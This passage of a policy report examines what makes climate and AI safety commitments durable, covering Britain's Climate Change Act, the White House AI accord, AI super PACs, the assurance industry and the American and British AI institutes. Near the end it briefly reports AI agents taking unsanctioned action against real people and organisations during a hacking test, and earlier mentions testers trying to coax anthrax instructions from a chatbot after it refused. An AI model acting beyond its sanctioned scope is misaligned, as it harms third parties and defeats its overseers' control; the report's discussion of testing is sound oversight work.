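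The United Kingdom has relied more heavily on a statute and an expert body than any of the other countries described here. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 sets a legally binding target for emissions in 2050. The target was originally a cut of 80 percent from the 1990 level, and since 2019 it has been a cut of at least 100 percent, after counting what forests and other measures remove. The government must set a limit on emissions, known as a carbon budget, for each five-year period 12 years in advance, and publish a plan capable of meeting it. The act is now the main domestic law behind Britain's promises under the Paris Agreement, though it was passed seven years before the agreement.

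An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers must reply but need not follow its advice. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) recounts that the Conservative leader David Cameron wanted the committee to have executive powers and the Labour government refused. Two Friends of the Earth campaigners had drafted the original bill, and Labour took it up only after Cameron had. About 465 MPs voted for the act, and five Conservatives voted against.

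Campaign groups enforced the act by taking the government to court, without any company having to organise. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for the sixth carbon budget was unlawful because it left out too much detail about how the target would be met. Ministers published a new plan in March 2023, which the court also found unlawful in May 2024. Both rulings went against Conservative governments that were becoming less supportive of climate policy. But the judges could only order a better plan, and they did not order specific measures such as insulating houses or closing gas boiler factories.

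The policies meant to meet the targets had much less protection. Governments often "chopped and changed" them, as Oxford University's Smith School puts it, while leaving the framework alone. *The Quest for Durability* distinguishes between the survival of a policy's goals, the survival of the taxes, subsidies and rules that serve them, and the policy's results. The British goal became stricter in 2019, but the subsidies were less secure. Britain cut support for renewable energy when that support cost consumers about £1 billion a year, while Germany kept paying about €7 billion. Britain gave investors a dependable target but not a dependable subsidy, which would have benefited them more.

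The agreement between the parties has since collapsed. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party won a majority at the next election, due by August 2029 (Ward, London School of Economics). The Conservative Party (2025) says it would replace the act with an energy strategy that puts "cheap energy first". Reform UK, which is further to the right and was then leading the polls, wants to drop the net-zero target and, according to Hobhouse (2026), the act as well. Scientists, business leaders and the former Conservative prime minister Theresa May criticised Badenoch's pledge. Badenoch calls the act a burden on the economy. The committee's latest estimate puts the net cost of reaching the target at £116 billion over 25 years, or about £70 per person per year.

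The act's timetable required a decision on the seventh carbon budget in June 2026. *A decisive moment* (Holder, 2026) reports that the House of Commons approved the budget by a comfortable majority, with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens in favour and the Conservatives and Reform against. *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (UK Parliament, 2026) lists a motion by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie for 2 September to bring in a repeal bill. Such bills almost never become law without the government's help, so the motion was mostly a way to advertise the party's position.

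A Conservative or Reform government could pass its own repeal bill fairly easily. Britain has no president to veto it, and the unelected House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year. Under the act, a government that would rather neglect its climate duties has to repeal them openly. This helps protect the duties when a government would be embarrassed to be seen retreating, but does little when it campaigned on repeal. Repeal would not take Britain out of the Paris Agreement, but it would remove the duties that campaigners have been able to enforce in court.

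### How strong is the evidence?

These cases were not chosen at random, and several other things were happening in each of them. For climate policy, at least, *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and sorts it by how well it separates cause from coincidence.

One study of agencies covers 169 countries from 2000 to 2021. Countries created climate ministries in different years, so researchers could compare changes in emissions in countries that had just created one with changes in countries that hadn't. A new ministry reduced emissions by a total of 1.06 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person after five years, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero in countries without capable governments. A government may also create a ministry because it has already decided to cut emissions, so the ministry may not have caused the cuts. The comparison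 reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Laws seem to have small effects on average. In a comparison across countries, climate legislation was associated with a cut in emissions of 0.78 percent in the short run and 1.79 percent in the long run. Meeting the world's climate goals would take cuts of about 7 percent a year. Ireland and Finland copied parts of the British act with disappointing results, because their enforcement and monitoring differed from Britain's.

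There is better evidence that companies invest more when they expect a rule to last. American electricity regulators can reduce the profits they allow a utility after it has built a power station, and utilities know this. One study used differences between states to estimate that utilities would hold 59 percent more capital in the long run if regulators could bind themselves in advance. That figure comes from a model of the electricity industry in general, but Norland's paint producers faced the same problem before they built their plants.

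The more people must agree to a change, the harder it is to undo existing policy, whichever side it favors. When the German government tried to cut solar subsidies in 2012, the upper house, which represents the states, blocked the bill, and states with renewable energy jobs led the resistance. Beneficiaries and institutions reinforced each other here, because state governments spoke for the companies and had a veto. A veto can also stop a climate law from passing, and coal regions have used theirs that way.

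Campos and colleagues conclude that institutions can give a government more to lose from a reversal, but cannot stop one that is willing to accept the loss. This fits the British and American cases well. However, their review covers domestic policy, not international agreements, and none of the studies it describes tests whether an implementing law or an agency kept a country in a treaty. The main evidence on that question is still case histories, which can show how a law delayed or prevented a reversal, but not how often laws do so.

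### How governments weaken an agency

A government that can't repeal a law may find it easier to keep the people who apply it from doing their jobs, most simply by giving them too little money or too few staff. Such shortages may also be unintended. Britain has had trouble carrying out its climate plans despite having binding targets and an independent committee, and Campos and colleagues cite research that attributes this to decades of privatisation and public-sector cuts. China's ozone inspectors had legal authority over foam makers for years before the ministry bought them portable detectors.

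A government can also tell an agency to do the opposite of what it was set up to do. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed its own finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous, using the same scientific and legal staff structure that had produced the finding. An expert body is especially useful to a government that wants a reversal, because the reversal looks more credible coming from the agency that made the original rule. Opponents can sue, but they must persuade a court that the agency's reasoning is inadequate, and judges often defer to agencies on technical matters.

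Renaming an agency is milder and may mean nothing, or may signal a change of purpose, as when the American and British AI institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Merging an agency into a larger department goes further, because its staff then report to people with other priorities. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, had about 250 employees and a director who could take his views directly to the president. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted it abolished. In April 1997, Clinton agreed to fold it into the State Department. Days later, the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Helms had been holding up. Congress carried out the deal in October 1998 with a spending law that made the convention enforceable in the United States and closed the agency, which had helped negotiate the convention.

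An agency is harder to abolish if the legislature created it than if the executive did. Britain set up a Department of Energy and Climate Change in 2008, and Theresa May abolished it in July 2016, on her second day as prime minister, without needing a vote in Parliament. Its duties under the Climate Change Act passed to the new business department, which had to meet the same carbon budgets. The Climate Change Committee kept working, because the act had created it and only Parliament could close it. Three years later, the committee advised May's government to adopt a net-zero target, and the government did so.

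## Which companies would defend AI safety commitments, and which would fight them?

DuPont could accept the end of CFCs because it expected to sell the replacement to the same customers. AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell. If an agreement barred a company from training models above a certain level of capability, the company would lose its next planned product and have nothing similar to offer instead.

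Most AI safety commitments so far have required much less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee review the results. These steps add to the cost of a model, but the company can still sell it.

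### What could take the place of the substitute?

For commitments of this kind, a tested model is probably the closest equivalent to a CFC substitute. A bank might pay more for a model with a credible auditor's report. But the developer can charge a higher price only if buyers trust the report and competitors can't undercut it with untested models. Makers of CFC substitutes had the same problem until governments capped the supply of CFCs, which were cheaper.

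Legal protection could also give developers a reason to defend safety commitments. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to submit to private certifiers licensed by the government. In exchange, the law would shield developers from certain lawsuits when customers misuse their models. A developer that had come to rely on this shield would lose it if Congress repealed the scheme.

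Neither of these would compensate a company for a model it was not allowed to build. A limit on capability could still benefit a company by holding back its rivals. The leading developer would keep its lead and could stop spending so much to stay ahead, while a company in fourth place would be stuck there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI development. He may want this because he thinks the technology is dangerous, but a slowdown would also benefit his company commercially as long as it was at or near the front.

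### Developers that can afford the rules

Large developers can afford testing and reporting much more easily than small ones. If these cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A large company may therefore gain an advantage over smaller competitors from such requirements, even if it supports them sincerely.

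A company also has more reason to defend a rule it wrote. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the White House accord and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. The accord was one page long and had no penalties or deadlines. Microsoft and Amazon sent senior figures to the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but did not sign.

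The signatories added dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By the end of January, each company is supposed to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

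The accord could still give the signatories a reason to want a law. They agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps". A company that pays for auditors would presumably like Microsoft and Amazon to pay for them too, and DuPont wanted controls on its European competitors for the same reason. If some signatories lobby Congress in 2027 to make audits compulsory, that will be much better evidence of support than their signatures.

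Large AI developers have readily agreed to safety commitments. In May, Euronews (2026) reported that they had agreed to let the American government's AI institute evaluate their models. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as modeled on the American body that oversees brokers. In December, several of the same companies and Microsoft signed ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The companies probably do not expect any of these commitments to be very expensive, since they made so many in eight months.

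### State laws and the campaign to override them

Two American states have turned some of these promises into legal duties. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they followed European or federal arrangements instead.

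Many companies would rather have one federal law that overrides the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from the bill that cut the clean-energy credits, but proposals to override state rules returned in 2026. A White House framework would override state laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that House members from both parties proposed a temporary override and wanted to write some existing federal programmes into law.

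The companies have a fair point, since a model released online reaches every state at once and fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow. But the effect on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress adopted duties like those in SB 53, every large developer in the country would have to meet them. If it overrode the states and left only voluntary accords, companies could keep signing safety commitments even though the enforceable rules were gone.

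This disagreement has drawn a great deal of money into elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Two networks of them have formed:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
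| Spending on Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

These figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, and Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

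Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, was founded in August 2025, and supporters of regulation founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) describes Leading the Future's spending as an attempt to block state rules and punish the legislators who promote them. The clearest example of such a legislator was Bores, who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. His race accounted for about 40 percent of the two networks' spending in all the year's primaries.

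Bores lost, although his supporters had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a clear victory for opponents of AI rules. In the general election, Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican in South Carolina, Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats, where it could have little effect on the result.

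Success rates are a poor measure of this spending. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which the AI groups imitated, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them, and that the defeats have weakened that influence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

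On election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. People who object to a data centre near their homes may care about electricity bills or noise and have no view on safety audits, so these results do not show support for laws like SB 53. But they make it riskier for a politician to be seen as the industry's candidate. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, was already asking the new Congress for such standards two days after the election.

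Anthropic is the only leading developer that has put substantial money behind stronger rules. No safety commitment created that support, since its founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety. In this respect, Anthropic is more like the American mayors who supported the Kyoto Protocol than like DuPont. If OpenAI came to support stronger rules, that would be better evidence that commitments create defenders, but its record so far is mixed. The company has signed accords and helped to plan a standards body, while its president has been one of the largest donors to opponents of stronger rules.

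### Smaller and open-weight developers

Some developers could not keep certain promises even if they had the money. An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and change it. Ball points out that such a developer often can't monitor how people use the model, and that users can remove its safeguards, frequently at little cost. A company that keeps its weights private can promise to watch for misuse and to withdraw a dangerous model, but an open-weight developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

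A rule that required these things would give private models a market advantage, even if that wasn't its purpose, so open-weight developers would have good commercial reasons to fight it. Many also believe that open models help research and competition, and Ball himself thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced ones probably still outweighed their additional risks.

Legislators can avoid some of this opposition by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties. An exempt company has less reason to fight a rule, but it also gains nothing that would lead it to defend the rule. The exemption may not last, either. Ball notes that a threshold based on model size catches more companies as computing gets cheaper, because today's most advanced model soon becomes an ordinary one. He would rather regulate the few leading companies, including all the models they build.

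Start-ups could benefit from commitments that come with a respected certificate. A hospital already knows Google's name but may never have heard of a company with 30 employees, so the certificate would help the smaller company more. However, Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, warns in an article for Fortune that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers. In that case, certification would shut start-ups out.

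### An industry that sells assurance

Independent evaluators and auditors would gain most directly from AI safety commitments, because they sell the work that the commitments require. In August 2026, some of them helped found the Partnership for Assurance, Credibility, and Trust on AI, or PACT AI. MyChesCo's *SolasAI Joins Coalition to Set AI Assurance Standards* describes the group's members as businesses, technical specialists, AI insurers and civil society representatives. The group plans to develop policies and professional standards and to expand the market for checking AI systems. One founding member, the Swiss software company Modulos, says it wants "a real AI assurance market" (Modulos (2026)).

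This looks like the beginning of a trade association whose members would lose money if governments stopped caring about AI assurance. Governments have supported such an industry before, as when American officials helped launch the Farm Bureau. The British government is deliberately doing the same for AI assurance. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a plan for the sector, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, in September 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government has since set up a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing.

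But most of PACT AI's members have little to do with the largest developers. SolasAI, for instance, sells software that helps lenders and insurers check their systems for unfair treatment. On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, PACT AI's director, Bri Treece, discusses PACT AI as a response to a neglected problem, how organisations use AI in their own products and operations. A bank will want to know whether its loan software discriminates even if no developer ever signs a safety accord, so a company like SolasAI could keep its customers without one.

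Auditors of the leading developers depend on commitments, but they are few and their clients choose them. If each of the accord's six signatories paid $5 million a year for audits, the whole market would be worth $30 million a year. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on congressional races in the 2026 elections. Auditors could pay for a lawsuit or a few lobbyists, but not a campaign on that scale. An auditor would also hesitate to lobby against a client that could replace it next year.

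The accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the most serious risks out of its report. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of the auditors' work.

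Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, as Desai acknowledges, but her argument is still a good one. An evaluator's independence can become complicated, as it did for Scale AI. When it announced its role as the American institute's first outside evaluator, Scale described a system in which the government creates tests and independent organisations carry them out. Scale also sold training data to developers, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of the company. Even if Scale's technical staff were perfectly honest, Meta's competitors would have had reason to worry about letting it examine their models.

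Regular retesting would give auditors a larger and steadier stake in AI safety commitments. Desai mentions a new service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests every quarter. A developer would have to buy four rounds of tests a year, and the auditor would have staff whose jobs depended on them. Quarterly testing is also safer than testing a model once, because developers change their models so often.

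### Insurers, security suppliers and chipmakers

Insurers need to know how often a system fails before they can set a premium, so they would benefit from common tests and published incident reports. Armilla, which sells insurance for AI systems, has joined a consortium writing certification standards and argues that neutral standards provide more credible evidence than any company's own framework. Armilla's *Building the Infrastructure for Insurable AI* explains that proof of performance and compliance helps determine whether a customer qualifies for cover.

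Insurers can put pressure on companies without an international agreement, by refusing to cover those whose models have not been tested. This makes insurers useful, but also less dependent on governments. They also have a limited interest in preventing the worst accidents. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a $10 million accident as from a $10 billion one. It therefore has good reason to support tests for common failures, but much less reason to campaign for a limit on models that might cause a catastrophe.

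Security suppliers would sell more if developers had to protect their models from theft or keep AI agents inside test environments, but there is little evidence that these suppliers are organising. Trust3 AI's *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026) announces a group that will write standards for AI used by businesses. Like most of PACT AI's members, its customers have reasons to buy protection whatever the largest developers promise, because thieves and foreign spies will keep attacking companies even if every accord collapses.

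Chipmakers sell to nearly everyone who trains or runs a model. Audits of developers cost them little, since audited developers still buy chips, and this may explain why Huang could promote the White House accord so readily. But a limit on the computing power used to train models could reduce chip sales directly. In 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The dispute was about trade, but it shows that the company will resist a rule that restricts whom it can sell to.

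Chipmakers could gain from a requirement that large computing centres use chips with built-in monitoring. A manufacturer that had designed such a chip would have a product to defend, as Hillphoenix did with its carbon dioxide systems. It would support the rule more strongly if competitors needed years to catch up. But customers who disliked the monitoring would oppose the rule, and some of them are the developers that buy most of the chips.

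### Companies that build on other people's models

A hospital software company that adapts a large developer's general model would prefer the developer to make the model safe first, so that it doesn't have to pay for that work itself. The developer would prefer to leave the work to the software company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a game-theory model of how rules affect these two kinds of company.

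In the model, a regulator first announces minimum safety levels for the developer, the specialist company or both. The two companies then bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer builds its AI model, and the specialist adapts it and can make it safer. If either company walks away, neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and the cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount done.

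An example with made-up numbers shows the main results. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $4 million, which two companies split evenly. Adding x units costs a company x² million dollars. With no rules, each company adds safety until the next small improvement would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue, which happens at one unit. The product then has two units of safety and brings in $8 million. Each company receives $4 million, spends $1 million and earns $3 million in profit.

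| Minimum safety rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Finished product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | $3.2 million | $0.64 million |
| General model must reach 2, finished product 4 | 2 | 4 | $4 million | $4 million |

In the second row, only the specialist has a legal duty. The developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 1.6 units, so it does no safety work. The specialist does all of it and still makes a small profit, so it stays in the business. The product ends up less safe than it was without any rule. Laufer and his co-authors find that weak rules on specialists alone can backfire in this way under a wide range of conditions.

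In the third row, both companies must do more safety work than they would choose to do alone, and both earn more. This is possible because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but shares the revenue with the other, so both do too little without the rule. The rule assures each company that the other will do its part. Each would lose $1 million if the government repealed the rule, so both have a reason to defend it.

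That result depends on customers being willing to pay for safety, but some of the most serious risks fall on other people. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, customers who bought the model to write advertisements lose nothing and won't pay more to prevent the attack. A rule against such harm would only cost both companies money. The result also depends on a regulator being able to measure safety and enforce its minimum. The basic version of the economic model leaves out rival developers, which might sell a cheaper product from a country without the rule.

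European companies have had a chance to show whether preparing for AI rules makes them want to keep those rules. The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. Many of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and delayed them until December 2027, and others until August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

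Many companies had begun to prepare by then. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reports that 3,265 companies and organisations had joined a voluntary programme to prepare for the act, and that more than 230 of them had promised specific steps ahead of the deadlines. The Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* says participants' feedback informed its proposal to simplify the act. It does not break that feedback down by company, so it does not show whether any pledgers objected to the delay, as the refrigerant makers did.

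Companies may object less to a delay than they did in the refrigerant case, where Hillphoenix had built products that supermarkets no longer had to buy. A bank that spent two years documenting its lending software can still use the documents, and it would lose few customers if other banks got more time to write theirs. It might even welcome the delay, which would postpone the cost of keeping its records up to date. The European companies most like Hillphoenix are those that sell compliance software and audits, because a delay gives their customers a reason to put off buying.

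### Would the defenders capture the rules?

Companies that support a rule may want to shape it for their own benefit. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count an outcome as regulatory capture only if it harms the public and results from industry influence. A good rule that a company lobbied for is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that a government made without industry influence.

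Researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most of the interviewees worked in research, civil society or government in the United States, and the researchers approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts said companies shape policy through agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in ten. These counts don't measure how well each method works.

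Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. They worried less that large companies would welcome strict rules to keep out smaller ones, which is the concern in most public arguments about capture in AI. They mentioned efforts to widen the European exemption for open-source models and to narrow the definition of an advanced model. One feared that companies would shift requirements from the developers of general models to the businesses that use them. In the example above, that change would raise the developer's profit and make the product less safe.

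Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They were interviewed before California and New York passed their laws and before the large election networks existed, so they might answer differently now. They were also a small group chosen partly for convenience, and people outside industry may be quicker to suspect capture. Still, Leading the Future's campaign against state laws is the kind of influence they described.

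In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that regulators come to serve the industries they regulate, often by making it harder for new companies to enter, because the industry has much more at stake in the regulator's decisions than any member of the public does. This kind of reasoning, which economists call public choice, suggests that a single national AI regulator would give the largest developers one office to influence. They could offer it experts and data that nobody else has, and might persuade it to require exactly the safety procedures they already use.

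Ball thinks a central regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political reasons. Under his proposal, the government would license several private certifiers, which would compete on cost and methods. Developers could choose among them or decline to take part. If one certifier became too close to a large company or kept using outdated tests, others could offer something better. Ball thanks Treece, who now runs PACT AI, among others, for supporting his work.

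A developer might choose the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a lax certifier's licence. But officials would need the skill and independence to recognise poor work, and the industry would have a reason to influence them. Competition among certifiers changes where capture might happen and may make it harder, but a competent public authority would still be needed.

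Companies can also write the rules when there is no regulator. Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord, and the signatories will choose their own auditors. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research from independent sources and requiring more transparency about lobbying. These measures would help officials judge a company's claims without relying on the company. Wei and colleagues also note that businesses sometimes accuse each other of capture when it suits them, so an investor's warning about "regulatory capture" may itself be lobbying.

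Even an assurance industry independent of developers could end up defending outdated rules. Auditors who had trained hundreds of people to use a particular checklist would lose money if a government replaced it, so they might defend it long after it had stopped covering the important risks. DuPont defended HCFCs for similar reasons. AI rules can become outdated much faster than refrigerant rules. Ball points out that several legal thresholds based on the computing power used in initial training missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to later training. A government that wanted auditors to defend safety testing could reduce this risk by guaranteeing that testing will continue while reserving the right to change the tests.

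## Could government institutes and researchers defend AI safety commitments?

Government AI institutes are publicly funded, so unlike commercial auditors, whose clients can replace them, they can report an unwelcome result without losing a customer. But they answer to ministers or to a president, who may themselves be trying to weaken a commitment.

### The American and British institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers, and neither can block a release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four British testers who tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, then tried again with a custom algorithm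 when it refused.

Both institutes outlived the governments that founded them, but both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. *UK AI Security Institute established* (ADS, 2025) links the new name to a focus on national security and crime. The government also said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

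| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly funding | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
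| Head in 2026 | An acting director, who also runs NIST | An interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| Created by statute? | No | No |

Published figures for the American institute's budget differ because some include a loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts only the $10 million from Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a $10 million loan that a government technology fund is paying out over two years. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the institute needs at least $84 million a year to do its job.

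Much of the American institute's technical work survived the change of administration. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute still makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and looks for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It has also gained a government customer, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. NIST announced an agreement to help that agency evaluate AI systems before buying them. In July the institute's staff still included Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI.

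President Trump ended the legal duty on developers on his first day in office, when he revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required companies training the largest models to give the government their safety test results. The institute also gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the spread of American AI and competition with China among the institute's main concerns. If a president wanted to leave an international safety agreement on the grounds that it burdened American companies, the institute's new task would align it with him.

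### How much of the American institute still works?

In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

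The White House then moved to take closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to have three senior officials from the institute report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked staff to report there informally. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the institute would gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

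They have a point, because the institute's distance from the White House had not given it much influence. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. The institute is part of that department and seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes a contest among the Treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff, business leaders and others with influence over the president.

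Also in June, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked for publication to resume within the month. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents resuming publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. The Associated Press reports that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

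The American institute still published some work. In July it and the British institute released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model trailed the leading American ones. The American institute is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model helps someone do harm. So the ban may have been aimed mainly at assessments of American models. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

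UK AISI, by contrast, has published embarrassing news about itself. It disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine test of hacking ability. According to Transformer, it also has more influence than its American counterpart, partly because of who works there. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. But this influence depends on the prime minister. A future government could close the institute without a vote in Parliament, as Theresa May did with the energy department in 2016.

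### A bill to make the American institute permanent

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the institute by law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, from California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, telling the committee that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources gave a more practical reason, a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

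The institute has many supporters. Kratsios told Obernolte at a hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In April the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter asking the House to fund the institute, on the grounds that this would serve the administration's own plans for AI (ARI, 2026). OpenAI has also asked for more funding for it. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would give it a legal basis (congress.wiki, 2026).

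Developers have practical reasons to want such institutes. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that the American one found. The companies got that expert help without paying an auditor. Microsoft writes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that working with both institutes will help it build public trust. But a company that likes free, voluntary testing might still fight a law that let the tester stop a release, so its support for the institute is weak evidence that it would defend a stricter commitment.

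By the summer the House bill had passed only its committee. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again. The new Congress may be receptive. In November members of both parties formed a caucus to work on AI safety laws (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

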